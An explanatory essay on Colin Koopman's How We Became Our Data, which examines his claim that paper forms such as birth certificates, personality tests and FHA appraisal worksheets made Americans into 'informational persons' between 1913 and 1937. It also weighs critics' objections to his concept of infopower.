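# Colin Koopman's argument in How We Became Our Data

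## What does it mean to say that we became our data?

*How We Became Our Data: A Genealogy of the Informational Person* (2019), by the University of Oregon philosopher Colin Koopman, is about the records that institutions keep on people, such as birth certificates, personality tests and credit files, and the forms that shape those records. Koopman argues that, besides describing people, these records became part of what it is to be a person in the United States between about 1913 and 1937. He argues that this happened on paper, before there were digital computers. He calls the result the "informational person", someone whose identity and possibilities of action consist partly of data about them.

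In a 2019 interview for the American Philosophical Association blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, Koopman said that no single event prompted the book, but that Edward Snowden's leak in 2013 had set "a loud bell ringing". The leaked classified documents exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. The public's dismay faded into helplessness, then apathy, and in some people a clever cynicism. Koopman thinks people still cared about the harm but lacked the concepts to say what mass data collection did to them, so they could not judge it or decide what to do about it. He offers no survey evidence for this, and people who understood the harm but saw no way to avoid it would look resigned in much the same way.

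Koopman argues that data have a politics of their own. Blank forms enrol people in identity categories from birth, and social burdens and benefits are then distributed according to those categories. He sees disputes over the categories as disputes about information itself, which cannot be fully understood in more familiar political terms. He also argues that this politics is about a century old. He told the Blog of the APA that social media and mass surveillance became possible only after people had begun to live as numbers and data points.

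Koopman believes that most discussion of privacy skips a step. A company can track people's data only if somebody has first turned those people into data. He admits that this sounds like a tautology, but it lets criticism start earlier. A privacy law governs what Facebook may do with the contents of a profile, but regulators seldom ask why the profile has those fields and no others.

### Genealogy as a method

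The "genealogy" in the subtitle is a method that Koopman takes from the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault. A genealogy is a history of how something that people now take for granted came about, written to show that it could have been otherwise. In *Infopolitics, Biopolitics, Anatomopolitics*, an article that previewed the book's political theory, Koopman (2018) uses Foucault's own phrase for the method, "history of the present". He also adopts the method while leaving open whether Foucault's concepts of power fit the present. In a symposium on the book at the online forum Syndicate, he compared this to the way a novelist can take George Eliot as a model of what one might achieve but would have no reason to reproduce her characters.

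The policy theorist Carol Bacchi uses the book to illustrate the genealogical procedure. The genealogist starts from something troubling in the present, assumes that it has a history, finds the practices that produced it, traces the consequences and looks for opportunities for change. Koopman adds the rule that one should look for the moment when a technique became something nearly everyone had to have, rather than for the first identity document. Isolated examples from earlier centuries therefore do not undermine his dates.

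A successful genealogy shows that a present arrangement is contingent. In a passage that Bacchi quotes from the book, Koopman writes that people who treat information as ahistorical tend to see its technologies as "closed, locked and unchangeable", but that its history includes moments when data were "glaringly open to contestation and recomposition". If officials once had to argue about what belonged on a form, later officials can argue about it again.

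It does not follow that the arrangement is bad. Koopman explained this limit in an earlier book, *Genealogy as Critique* (2013), where he distinguished Foucault's genealogies from those of Friedrich Nietzsche, who meant to subvert Christian morality by telling its history, and of Bernard Williams, who meant to vindicate the value of truth. Foucault used genealogy to raise problems about things taken as settled, without giving a verdict on them. By doing the same, Koopman avoids the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a thing true or false, good or bad, by its origins alone. But a reader who wants to know whether a particular form is unjust will need moral premises from elsewhere. Koopman accepts this, and told the Blog of the APA that turning people into data is "not itself immoral or unjust", but that it creates the conditions for abuse and so deserves more scrutiny than it gets.

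Koopman also acknowledges a debt to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued in the 1980s that new classifications can create new kinds of people. Once a label exists, people can recognise themselves under it and act accordingly, and others can treat them accordingly. Koopman uses a deliberately simple example to show how a technique can have the same effect. Engineers designed cars to carry people about. In time the people who used them came to think of themselves as drivers who needed cars, a kind of person nobody could have been in 1800, and carmakers refined their designs to suit them.

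### Represented by data, or partly made of them

In *Information before information theory*, Koopman (2019) writes, "We are constituted by our data." He rejects what he calls the comforting belief that our data represent us, a view most people would probably share. On that view, the person is complete first, and the record then reports some facts about them, accurately or not. *How We Became Our Data* opens with a similar claim. Ladelle McWhorter's review, excerpted in Progressive Geographies' *Colin Koopman, How We Became Our Data*, quotes the sentence "our information composes significant parts of our very selves".

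The claim that we became our data can be taken in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, data determine what a person can do. Daniel W. Smith, another contributor to the Syndicate symposium, notes that data can determine whether a bank approves a payment, a college admits an applicant, or a traveller crosses a border. All of this is true, but it is consistent with the view that a person exists before the record of her. If a guard turns a traveller back because of an error in her file, she is the same person she was that morning, and the file describes her incorrectly.

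In the strong sense, data are part of who a person is. Bacchi quotes the book as calling them "constitutive parts of who we can be". Koopman told David Marchese, in *Your Data Is Diminishing Your Freedom*, an interview for *The New York Times Magazine*, that he does not think people are only data, but that "you are your data, too". When Marchese suggested that a natural reply would be "I'm my mind, I'm my body", Koopman pointed out that a couple of centuries ago it would have been "I'm my soul". He meant that ideas of the self change and have recently come to include data, not that people lack bodies or souls. Erkan (2020) reads him the same way in *The Depth Conditions of Possibility*, a review of the book.

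Koopman rejects the idea that data identities are layers on top of a self, which he finds in John Cheney-Lippold's *We Are Data* (2017). The book describes how organisations such as Google, Facebook and the US National Security Agency decide what the information they gather about people means, and so construct identities over which those people have little control. Cheney-Lippold writes that we are "ourselves, plus layers upon additional layers" of algorithmic identity. Elsewhere he denies that people are literally made of data, since he can look down at his typing fingers and see no code. Koopman thinks this abandons what made the book's title interesting. He replies that informational identities are "true aspects of ourselves" and do not cover a truer self. The remark about fingers does not really count against Koopman's view, because he is not making a claim about what bodies consist of.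 Citizenship is not part of anyone's body either, but it can still be a true aspect of a person. The disagreement matters in practice because, if data identities are layers, people could in principle shed them and retreat to the self underneath. If Koopman is right, no such retreat is possible, and people are left to argue about which formats they should live with.

Koopman's claim that forms distribute burdens and benefits does not need the strong reading. A family refused a mortgage because of an entry on an appraisal form loses the house whether or not the entry is part of who they are. But Koopman also claims that a new kind of person came into being, and the weak reading does not support that. He needs the strong reading, in its limited form, to argue that the categories themselves should be disputed because people come to understand themselves through them. If records only gave or denied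 opportunities to people who were already fully formed, accurate records and fair decisions would be remedy enough.

Koopman's case that we became our data follows Hacking. Who someone is includes what they can do and how they think of themselves. Data formats help determine both, so data are part of who someone is. The example he gave Marchese was the credit score, which many people tend anxiously, do not understand, and might well call essential to who they are. His argument is weaker when he relies on the fact that data are inescapable, since income tax is inescapable too and few people would call it a part of themselves. He needs evidence that people adopted the categories and lived by them, which the histories in the book must provide.

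### Formats and fastening

Koopman explains how this happens using two terms: a format is the fixed shape that data must take to count as data, and formatting is the work of imposing that shape. D'Cruz (2019), in *Colin Koopman, How We Became Our Data*, reports that the book's model case is the form with checkboxes and blanks. If such a form has one box for "married" and one for "single", a couple who have separated but not divorced must pick whichever is less wrong, and their situation never becomes data.

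Koopman uses the word "fastening" for what formats do to people, and he intends two meanings. Formats tie people to set categories, and they also speed up how people are handled. Koopman's 2018 article gives the small-scale example of an email address, which ties its owner into a network of obligations to reply and also makes replying much quicker.

The social media profile is his fuller example. Users declare their tastes in books, films or music by picking titles from a database of suggestions, which the site has filled with other users' interests. It is hard to publicly like an obscure record that nobody has entered. Users can also display a friendship only with someone who has a profile. These limits tie users down. The site also speeds them up by making it very fast to find, befriend, message and share things with people, and their phones buzz all day with invitations to do more.

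These effects reinforce each other, as D'Cruz observes. Software can match, sort and notify millions of people quickly because their entries all follow the same format, and quick results give people a reason to enter more. Koopman stresses that formats shape people before they begin to consider what to do, without commanding particular acts.

The politics of a web page's format lies in its particular design, since every web page has a format. In the Syndicate symposium, Koopman contrasts the Facebook profile with the personal homepage of the early web. Everything about the profile prompts users to specify themselves by familiar categories of race, gender and sexuality. A homepage has a technical format too, but that format doesn't require its maker to consider those categories. The profile also gives some support to the strong reading, because it has made a certain sort of person possible.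 Koopman notes that someone's self-image can now be tied to the popularity of their posts, or their self-conception drawn largely from the options on a profile page.

### Whether people want to be data

In the Syndicate symposium, Corey McCall's central objection is that Koopman leaves out how much people want to be subjects of data. Foucault held that people are subjects of power both passively, because they find themselves inside a system, and actively, because they put themselves there. McCall thinks Koopman describes the passive side very well but neglects the active one. He compares today's users to ordinary people in eighteenth-century France who petitioned for a *lettre de cachet*, an order for the authorities to act against someone who had wronged them, often a relative. The petitioners put their private lives on record because they wanted the king's power on their side. Most users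 today polish their profiles without being forced to, and McCall argues that people who measure their day in likes and retweets also work at making themselves legible. Any plan for resistance, in his view, has to deal with that wish. In his reply, Koopman notes that the Foucault scholar Daniele Lorenzini had made a similar suggestion about desire in a review of the book.

Koopman answers that he meant to include the active side from his first sentence, "We are swaddled in data," since newborns soon howl for the swaddling they never asked for. But he resists treating desire as the explanation for what people do with their data. A well-drilled soldier has made the drill part of himself, and we can describe what he does without knowing whether he wants to be that way. Koopman asks whether academics want to be the kind of people who carefully order their CVs, and says he does not know. His account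 focuses on what people do with their data, and he leaves open whether desire explains it in a given case, which he considers a question for historical research.

This seems a good enough defence of the claim about identity. Someone who keeps up a CV because employers insist on it lives through the format as much as someone who enjoys the task. The defence is less convincing on resistance, McCall's main concern, because people who take part only because they must will leave when they have an alternative, while those who want to take part probably won't. Koopman also relies on people's desires more than he admits. To show that the book included the active side, he points to how eager Americans were to have the Social Security Board enumerate them, or to let a pencil-and-paper test reveal their personality, and eagerness is hard to describe without mentioning what people wanted.

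### The plan of the book

The chapters follow data from collection to use, as the contents list in Foucault News' *Colin Koopman, How We Became Our Data* shows. Part I has three histories. "Inputs" covers identity documents between 1913 and 1937, "Processes" covers the measurement of psychological traits between 1917 and 1937, and "Outputs" covers the use of racial data in housing credit decisions between 1923 and 1937. Part II has two theoretical chapters. In "Diagnostics" Koopman argues that formatting is a distinct kind of power, which he calls infopower, and in "Redesign" he asks how people might contest and remake the formats.

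## How did paper forms turn people into data?

### Birth certificates

Koopman begins *How We Became Our Data* with a baby born in a car on the way to a Los Angeles hospital in 2017. Because she wasn't born at the hospital, her parents had to register the birth themselves, and they waited more than a month for an appointment. County officials required proof that she had been born alive, which her parents could provide by bringing her along. The people who designed the form had included a blank for the place of birth, so her certificate now reads "Automobile".

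The statistician Cressy Wilbur recalled that no two states used the same birth and death forms at the time of the 1900 census, according to the University of Oregon's *Birth Certificate Standardization* web page. Many offices recorded births in bound index books, which held plenty of entries but were hard to search. In 1903 the Census Bureau and the American Public Health Association published a standard birth certificate, along with a model law for states to adopt. *Standard Forms of Power* (Koopman, Sheehey and colleagues, 2018) counts 33 items on the form, including the child's full name and sex, the place of birth, the father's colour or race, and whether the child was legitimate. The sheet measured six inches by eight so that clerks could tell it from a death certificate at a glance.

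Some of these fields fixed details that had previously varied or been ambiguous. Around 1842, the small Scottish town of Buckie had 25 people called George Cowie. In 1890, the US government announced a project to standardise Native American names, but it had failed by 1913. The birth certificate succeeded without anyone being ordered to adopt a permanent first name and surname, because parents had to fill in the blank and other offices then relied on what they wrote. In the same way, someone else chose the child's sex from the options allowed. Koopman adds that the early forms had fields for both parents' occupations and race (after some debate over whether to call it "race" or "color"), so a child's record also began with the family's social position.

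A doctor or midwife took the completed form in person to a local registrar, who checked it for gaps. Once a month the registrar sent the originals to the state office and certified that there had been no other births. The planners wanted districts small enough for registrars to know personally whether their files were complete. The system worked badly for a decade. As late as 1915 only ten states registered at least 90% of their births, and Wilbur thought that about half of the country's births went unrecorded. Deaths were easier to register because a sexton could not bury a body without a permit showing that an official had registered the death, while parents could take a baby home without any such proof.

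It was also hard to measure how many births were missing from the records, because no reliable count of births existed. The Children's Bureau, a federal agency under Julia Lathrop, developed a test from 1913 onwards. Volunteers from the General Federation of Women's Clubs went from house to house, filled in blank certificates for a certain number of babies in their neighbourhoods, then looked for the same babies in the registrar's files. If they found 200 babies and the registrar had records for 170, registration in that area was about 85%. This method didn't require knowing the total number of births. The Census Bureau took over the test in 1917. It admitted a state to its Birth Registration Area once the state registered 90% of births, and in the 1920s the American Child Health Association led a campaign to bring in the remaining states.

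The dates in different accounts mark different steps. The standard form and the model law date from 1903. In *Informational selves*, a review of the book, Johannes Lenhard dates American birth certificates from 1905, when Pennsylvania had its first bill, although some New England states had kept fairly good registers in the nineteenth century. Koopman's chapter starts in 1913, the year of the first audit. The National Center for Health Statistics dates the Birth Registration Area from 1915, the year its data begin, while Koopman and colleagues say that the Census Bureau created it in 1916. The last states joined the area in 1933. The chapter continues to 1937 to cover Social Security, whose administrators assigned numbers to more than 90% of eligible workers in about three months.

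The success of 1933 was incomplete. Eriksson, Niemesh and Thomasson (2017), who re-estimated births for 1915 to 1940, report that between 15% and 25% of African-American births in Southern states went unregistered. A state could still pass the test, because if 30% of its births were to Black parents, officials could miss a fifth of those and a twentieth of the rest and register just over 90% overall. The historian Susan Pearson (2022), in *Birth Registration and the Administration of White Supremacy*, adds that registration among Native Americans did not reach 90% until after the Second World War. This evidence is consistent with Koopman's claim that registration became an expectation for everyone, but registration reached some groups later than others.

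The gaps mattered more as certificates became more useful. In 1919 the Children's Bureau published a guide to its registration test that opens "Who are you? What is your name?" The guide then says that anyone can answer such questions, but some people would find it hard to prove their answers. In 1921 an Illinois health officer listed school admission, permission for a child to work, draft status, citizenship, inheritance and pensions among the things a certificate helped to establish.

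Koopman argues that lacking documents can be a serious disability only where an office can expect to see them. Americans in the nineteenth century rarely used birth certificates to prove who they were, so a person without one lost little. Legislators could not sensibly make employers check children's ages on paper until most working families had the documents. After that, an employer could turn away a fifteen-year-old who was old enough to work but could not prove it. Pearson shows that the people most likely to suffer for lack of documents were those who were not white, lived in the countryside, or were born outside a hospital.

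Having a certificate could be just as harmful. In 1936 Cyril Sunseri asked a New Orleans court to annul his one-year marriage to Verna Cassagne, arguing that she was "a person of color" and that Louisiana law therefore forbade the marriage. Cassagne replied that the ancestor in question had been an Indian. Friends and relatives testified that people had always regarded her and her mother as white, and she had been born on a white maternity ward. But her birth certificate and other family records classed her as coloured. The trial and appeal courts gave more weight to the documents and annulled the marriage.

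Pearson tells this story to show that registration helped produce racial classifications as well as record them. Before the Civil War, courts had usually judged race by reputation and conduct, such as whether a man voted or served on juries, and they often set aside documents about ancestry. The legal historian Ariela Gross thinks that reputation continued to matter more than paperwork. Pearson makes the more limited claim that by the twentieth century documents could supplement local knowledge and sometimes replace it, which is close to what Koopman's argument requires.

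Her evidence also complicates his account. States had put race on their birth forms from the beginning, mainly to serve racial science, but people often left the field blank. Connecticut's secretary of state complained about this in 1850, and a registrar in Michigan was still complaining in 1879. The field became powerful when segregation laws gave officials a use for it. The Cassagne case also doesn't show someone coming to understand herself through a form. The certificate determined whom she could marry, but it overrode what she and her family believed her to be.

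### Personality tests

Psychology might offer better evidence of people adopting a category, since the subjects filled in the forms themselves. D'Cruz reports that Koopman traces the idea of personality from nineteenth-century French abnormal psychology, through William James, to the Americans who tried to measure it objectively between 1917 and 1937. The First World War gave them an opportunity because the army had many recruits to sort.

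In 1917 Robert Woodworth, a psychologist at Columbia University, began an early questionnaire for the army, the Personal Data Sheet. He wanted to pick out men likely to break down under the strain of war. It had 116 yes-or-no questions on matters such as sleep, fears and physical complaints. One answer to each question counted as a sign of neurosis, and a man's score was the number of such answers he gave. The war ended before the army could put the sheet into general use, but later testers borrowed heavily from it.

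This is a very pure form of formatting. A recruit who slept badly only because his child was ill had no way to say so, and two men with quite different troubles could get the same score. But an examiner could rank a roomful of strangers in an afternoon without talking to any of them, because the scores turned a trait into a quantity that one person could have more of than another.

Other psychologists wanted to know how many traits there were to measure. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert published a list of 17,953 English words for traits. In the Syndicate symposium, Smith, who looked up the list after reading Koopman, gives a sample of S words that includes "sad", "sagacious", "Samaritan" and "sarcastic". Researchers have kept returning to the list as raw material rather than as a test. *Personality Trait Descriptors*, by Condon, Coughlin and Weston, draws on it for a modern set of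 2,818 adjectives and reports how many American adults know each word.

Koopman concludes that, strictly speaking, people did not have "personalities" before psychologists formatted them. Smith calls the claim radical and compares it to Arnold Davidson's argument that there were no perverts until nineteenth-century doctors formed the concept of perversion. Taken literally, Koopman's claim is hard to believe. Allport and Odbert could collect their words only because English speakers had been calling one another sad and sarcastic for centuries, and lasting differences like these are a large part of what people mean by personality.

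A narrower version is more plausible. Before there was a scale of introversion, nobody could rank in the top tenth of the population for it, or worry about ranking there. D'Cruz reports an intermediate claim, that people could not understand themselves as introverts or extroverts until test results had consolidated those categories. But Carl Jung had already described both types in 1921, drawing on clinical observation and extensive reading. Koopman can reply that the tests led ordinary people to describe themselves in Jung's terms. That may well be right, but to show it he would need evidence of how ordinary people talked before and after the tests, which a history of the tests alone cannot supply.

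The case does fit Hacking's account of how people change under a label. Koopman (2022), in *The Political Theory of Data*, borrows Hacking's term, the "looping effect", and gives the example of someone a psychologist labels anxious. She may watch for her anxiety, use it to explain her past, or avoid situations she now thinks will bring it on. This comes closer to a person being partly made of data than anything in the history of birth registration, where other people mostly did the classifying.

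The case is weaker on what people could be refused. Lenhard complains that Koopman describes the tests in detail but neglects their politics. He wanted to know what the tests failed to measure, what their claim to objectivity rested on, and how their assumptions affected the results. The complaint is fair, because questionnaire scores distribute burdens only if an employer, a school or an army acts on them, and Woodworth's sheet came too late for the army to do so on any scale.

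### Redlining

The history of property appraisal includes many refusals, among them redlining, the denial of home loans because of the racial make-up of a property's neighbourhood. In the 1920s American estate agents tried to make valuation look like a science, with manuals and standard worksheets, and they treated race as one of the factors that determined a price. Frederick Babcock, who wrote one such manual, *The Appraisal of Real Estate* (1924), held that "racial and religious factors" affected the value of homes and that appraisers could calculate by how much. About ten years later he was chief underwriter at the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a New Deal agency that insured mortgages.

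The technical manuals Koopman studied let us follow an appraisal step by step. Suppose that in 1938 a family wants to buy a sound house on a street where some neighbours are Black.

1. *The survey.* An enumerator has already been down the street with a clipboard and a copy of Form B, from a 1935 manual by the FHA and the Works Progress Administration, which ran public employment schemes. The form has space for up to 29 facts about each dwelling. Box N is for "Race of Household", with the options white, Negro and other. If anyone in the household except a servant is not white, the enumerator must class the whole household as not white. A white man with a Black wife therefore counts as a Negro household, and a white family with a live-in Black cook counts as white.
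2. *The lookup.* Clerks compile the returns into tables and maps. The valuator who handles the family's application does not have to visit the neighbours, since he can look up the racial make-up of the area.
3. *The rating.* He fills in the FHA's Form 2015, "Report of Valuator". Under "Rating of Location" he must score the property's protection from "adverse influences". The 1938 *Underwriting Manual* tells him to find out whether "incompatible racial and social groups" are present, in order to predict whether they will "invade" the location. He combines this score with others by simple arithmetic, and it pulls down the rating of the location however good the house is.
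4. *The refusal.* If the total is too low, the FHA will not insure the mortgage. The bank would then have to bear the whole risk of default, and it turns the family down.

The effects spread beyond that family. When buyers cannot borrow, a seller has to find someone with cash or accept less, and prices in the street fall as the valuator predicted. Buyers and agents also learn to consider official appraisals when they decide what a house is worth. The sociologist Rose Helper called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1969, and Koopman agrees. A lender could conclude from the falling prices that he was only following the market.

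Koopman calls this "technological racism", a phrase D'Cruz quotes from the book. It means racial discrimination through ordinary technical procedures, which people can apply without necessarily feeling hostility or even thinking they are making a decision about race. Every dwelling had to be assigned a race on paper before some neighbourhoods could be scored lower because of race. In his reply to Jennifer Forestal in the Syndicate symposium, Koopman contrasts men carrying billy clubs with professionals who followed their manuals and refused Black families the subsidised mortgages they approved for white middle-class families.

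The record does not support the idea, which the phrase could suggest, that the technology produced the racism. Babcock and his colleagues chose to put race into the formula, and they wrote down their reasons. The forms let others repeat that choice thousands of times without having to make or defend it again. D'Cruz adds that the FHA could present its decisions as applying objective standards, which made the choice harder to see and therefore harder to challenge.

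This is the best of the three histories as evidence that formats can distribute burdens, but it is weaker evidence about identity. The people whom enumerators sorted into Box N did not apply the code to themselves, and many probably never learned it. Koopman's claim that racial identity came to depend partly on data holds for how banks and agencies treated people, but the manuals contain little about how those people thought of themselves.

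Manuals also show what officials told valuators to do, which may differ from what valuators did. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, an independent study by the economic historian Price Fishback and colleagues, found that from its earliest years the FHA did not insure mortgages in the poor urban neighbourhoods where most Black city-dwellers lived. It also found that in many cities the FHA judged neighbourhoods by block-level data from New Deal relief programmes and the census. This supports Koopman's link between the data enumerators collected and the refusal of loans, although poverty and race are difficult to separate in neighbourhoods like these.

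The findings of Fishback and colleagues fit less well with the better-known part of the story, the maps of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation. Congress set up the corporation in 1933 to refinance the mortgages of people at risk of losing their homes. Lenhard, following the book, describes it as among the first to redline maps, and quotes Koopman's statement that Black neighbourhoods "were invariably rated as Fourth grade", the lowest. But the corporation did not begin surveying cities until 1935, when it had already made most of its loans. Fishback and colleagues found that it lent widely in Black neighbourhoods, and that the FHA's pattern of exclusion came before the maps and hardly changed after them. If they are right, the red lines had little effect on where either agency did business, and the FHA's survey data and rating forms had much more to do with who got a mortgage.

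## Is the power of formats different from other kinds of power?

Koopman thinks that infopower, the kind of power that works by formatting, does something to people that older kinds of power do not. A sceptic could accept all three histories and still deny that they reveal a new kind of power. Legislatures made registration compulsory, health officials wanted the figures, and the FHA was a government agency, so perhaps forms just helped these authorities exercise familiar kinds of power. Koopman makes his case by comparing infopower with the three kinds of power that Foucault described.

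### Foucault's three kinds of power

Sovereign power forbids and permits, through law, command and violence. A king who bans a pamphlet and hangs its printer is using it.

Disciplinary power uses surveillance, examination and drill to train individual bodies to a norm, and is meant to produce people like the obedient pupil and the compliant employee. Koopman recalls Foucault's contrast between lepers, whom medieval towns cast out, and later plague victims, whom the authorities kept in assigned places and watched. Foucault saw this quarantine as an early form of discipline.

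Biopower regulates the life of a population through means such as statistics and public health. Foucault once used the word to cover discipline as well, but Koopman uses it only for power over populations. Discipline and biopower often work together, as in the example of school lunches that Koopman (2014) gives in *Michel Foucault's Critical Empiricism Today*. Training a child to eat her vegetables is discipline, while tracking whether schoolchildren across the country are healthier when they eat more vegetables is biopower. Officials could not do that tracking just by training children one at a time.

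Discipline and biopower both rely on norms, which Koopman contrasts with formats. A format determines which facts can become data before anyone compares them with a standard. A nurse who weighs a baby and finds it light for its age is applying a norm. But the original standard birth certificates had no blank for weight, according to a passage from the book that Erkan quotes, so they didn't record a baby's weight whether it was normal or not.

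### Techniques, operations and targets

Koopman distinguishes kinds of power by asking what techniques each uses, what operation it performs on people, and whom it targets. Techniques alone are not enough to tell them apart, because the same technique can perform different operations in different settings. Foucault's own example was the death penalty, which could be the repayment of a debt under one system and a symbolic marking of the body under another. Koopman's 2018 article compares the kinds of power as follows.

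| Kind of power | Techniques | Operation | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infopower | Formats and forms | Fastening | Informational persons |
| Biopower | Demographics, statistics, security | Regulating | Living populations |
| Disciplinary power | Surveillance, examination, drilling | Normalising | Individual bodies |
| Sovereign power | Violence, law, command | Forbidding and permitting | Legal citizens and enslaved subjects |

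Koopman presents these as simplified types. He adds that the three parts separate only in analysis, since every technique does something to somebody.

The table sets out Koopman's claim clearly but does not prove it. He coined "informational persons" and gave "fastening" its special meaning to make this claim, so the top row was bound to differ from the others. He needs a case in which a format ties people to categories and speeds up their handling, and in which forbidding, training and regulating do not explain what happened. His main candidate is the birth certificate.

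### Several kinds of power in one certificate

If a midwife registers a girl born in 1925, the date of birth on the girl's certificate will serve several kinds of power during her childhood.

The health department first uses the date on a girl's birth certificate to count her among the year's births, which is biopower. Officials needed the total number of births to calculate a reliable infant mortality rate, the number of babies who die divided by the number born. When she looks for a job, an inspector exercises sovereign power by using the same date to decide whether the law allows her to work. Disciplinary power is harder to find on the certificate itself, but a school exercises this power when it uses the date to admit her by age and then examine her against the standard for her age.

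Koopman and colleagues show that campaigners for registration knew it served more than one purpose. A 1908 Census Bureau pamphlet listed demographic, sanitary and legal uses, in increasing order of importance. An American Child Health Association poster said the "quickest and easiest way" to reduce a high recorded rate of infant mortality was to demand the registration of every birth. It added that a baby's citizenship, inheritance and right to work might also depend on registration.

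The poster's first point is partly a matter of arithmetic. If ten babies die in a city that has registered only 80 of its 100 births, the recorded rate is 125 deaths per thousand births. Once the city registers all 100, the recorded rate falls to 100 per thousand, though no more babies have survived. Health officials did then use the better figures to direct their work.

Koopman and colleagues call the certificate an "exchanger", Foucault's term for something that connects different practices and changes them while keeping them distinct. They use the idea to argue against the view that one kind of power replaces another in successive eras. Foucault himself said in 1978 that sovereignty, discipline and the management of populations form a triangle, and that none of them had replaced another.

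Their article covers only biopower and sovereign power. D'Cruz reports that Koopman adds infopower as a further "layer" in the book. The girl's certificate gave her a fixed name, a sex, a race and a parentage, and later offices could attach a school record, a Social Security number or a bank account to these data points. They could do this without training her or forbidding her anything.

Whether the power of formats is separate depends on how much other kinds of power can explain. Biopower does not explain why a birth certificate carries a name, because a mortality rate is a ratio of two totals and includes no names. The law explains more, since a court settling an inheritance must know who the heir is, but courts had settled inheritances for centuries without a standard record of everyone. Legal need does not fully account for a file that officials open on each child at birth and that banks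 and employers can later use for purposes no legislator had in mind. Koopman seems to be right that formats have some power the other kinds do not explain, though less than the contrast in his table suggests.

### Statistics and prison files before infopower

Koopman thinks Foucault's work on statistics and prison records did not already describe infopower, partly because Foucault said so little about either. The first volume of *The History of Sexuality* mentions statistics on only three pages, and Foucault discussed statistics most fully in lectures that he did not want published. *Discipline and Punish* has more on records, including the "mass of documents" that examinations leave behind and the permanent documentation that helps to produce the figure of the delinquent. In other lectures Foucault mentioned the savings books and work record books of the early nineteenth century. He never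 drew these remarks together into an account of information as a form of power.

That alone would not show much, because a concept can cover cases its inventor did not discuss, and the prison file fits quite comfortably under discipline. Koopman's better reason is historical. He thinks Foucault was right to give records a supporting part, because in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries they still served the purposes of the prison, the workplace or the census. Records became a power in their own right only after crossing two thresholds. First, the techniques spread beyond the institutions that had started them (generalisation), and later everyone could be expected to take part (universalisation).

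The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made plans for both kinds of power. He designed the panopticon, a building whose inmates never know whether anyone is watching, mainly for prisoners and perhaps some workers. He also proposed that every person in a nation should have a unique name and wear it as a tattoo on the wrist, as English sailors often did, so that nobody could evade the question "Who are you, with whom I have to deal?" The tattoo would have worked only if everybody had one, whereas a panopticon can work with a few hundred inmates. No government adopted the tattoo, but Koopman thinks paperwork served the same purpose more than a century later.

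Universality cannot be the whole difference, because many countries vaccinate nearly all their children and vaccination is still biopower. The Social Security number is a better example because it also bears on whom this power targets. In a passage that Erkan quotes, Koopman points out that passports relied on photographs, signatures and fingerprints, all of which refer back to a body. A Social Security number refers only to the unique information that it is. A clerk can find a worker's file, add to it and make payments based on it without knowing anything about her body, so it would be odd to say that the number works on bodies. The technique and target were new, but Congress set up Social Security to insure a population against old age, which is a typical aim of biopower.

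Koopman was more tentative in his 2014 chapter, where he argued that a population is itself a product of counting. He quoted revolutionary French officials who in 1792 ordered a count of the people, which proved enormously difficult, and asked whether anyone could conceive of the idea "without carrying it out". On this view, biopower depended on information from the start, and infopower developed within it. Koopman left open whether infopower had since become separate, and his best example of something new was modern finance, such as the packaging of risky mortgage debt into securities. By 2018 he had concluded that infopower was separate, and he placed the change between 1913 and 1938. His case rests on the histories, because the concepts alone are compatible with either view.

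### Can a form forbid?

In the Syndicate symposium, the political theorist Jennifer Forestal accepts that infopower differs from discipline and biopower but doubts that it differs from sovereign power. Koopman writes that a sovereign "expunges" what is not allowed, while what does not fit a format is left to "try again or go its own way". Forestal gives two cases in which people had no such freedom. In August 2020, the University of Virginia required students to test negative for the coronavirus before returning, but the website for ordering a test left out some states, including Rhode Island and New Jersey. Until 2016, the Common Application for American colleges made applicants choose "male" or "female" before they could reach the rest of the form. Forestal argues that these apparently accidental design choices shut people out much as a prohibition would.

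Forestal also draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French observer of American democracy. Tocqueville thought that democratic majorities seldom need to imprison or execute a dissenter, because they can leave him his life and property and treat him as a stranger. Forestal suggests that infopower might be the latest version of this, in which people format themselves in order to be recognised.

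Koopman concedes that a form offering only two genders and a guard who admits only male heads of household do not look entirely distinct, but he separates them by how they work. Following the sociologist Max Weber, he holds that sovereign power ultimately rests on physical violence, whereas infopower relies on formatting. He thinks Tocqueville, who worried about the tyranny of opinion, was describing something closer to discipline. John Stuart Mill had a similar worry and advised people to be eccentric, but Koopman observes that a real tyrant would already have forbidden that.

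This reply works well for the missing states. No official had decided to exclude students from Rhode Island, and a programmer could have let them in by adding the state to a menu. A student who blamed a hostile official would have misunderstood the problem and probably complained to the wrong office.

The distinction between the power of formats and other kinds of power works less well when a state enforces the form. Koopman and colleagues record that officials experimented with penalties for doctors who failed to register births and for registrars whose files were incomplete. Koopman can say, correctly, that force backed the duty to file, not the choice of blanks on the form. But enforcement makes a gap in the format very like a prohibition. A person may be legally required to complete a form that has no box for her circumstances. If she leaves the blank empty, she may be breaking the law,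 and if she fills it in, she has to misdescribe herself.

By Koopman's own test, the power of formats differs from sovereign power in technique, since a menu is not a threat. Its operation looks much the same, though, because the table defines sovereign power by forbidding and permitting, and compulsory forms do both. He can distinguish the two concepts only by giving technique more weight than operation. That seems acceptable, provided he gives up the suggestion that formats leave people who do not fit them unchanged.

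Koopman has a good reason to want separate concepts, since nobody can study how two kinds of power combine without first distinguishing them. *From Foucauldian Biopower to Infopower and Energopower* (Hasberg, 2019) mentions a German example of this combination, though for a different purpose. The constitutional court ruled that a binary choice of gender violated individual rights, and the government added a third option to identity documents. German job advertisements now use three categories as well. In this case, a sovereign institution changed a format, and employers' practice changed with it.

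### Are Foucault's categories timeless?

The philosopher Verena Erlenbusch-Anderson raises a problem of method in the same Syndicate symposium. Koopman appeals to history to distinguish infopower from recent theories of digital power, but he mostly compares definitions to distinguish it from Foucault's three kinds. Foucault arrived at discipline and biopower by studying particular places and periods, which did not include the United States in the 1920s. Comparing infopower with those concepts as they stand risks assuming that they apply there too. That would turn the results of historical research into timeless categories, which a genealogist should avoid.

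Koopman agrees that the book's exposition is uneven in this way, and replies that any such distinction needs both conceptual analysis and historical work. A historian needs concepts to know what to look for, and can only tell whether they fit by checking them against the history. Koopman says he kept asking during the research whether discipline or biopower would explain the documents, and found that they explained some aspects but "utterly fail" to make sense of many important ones.

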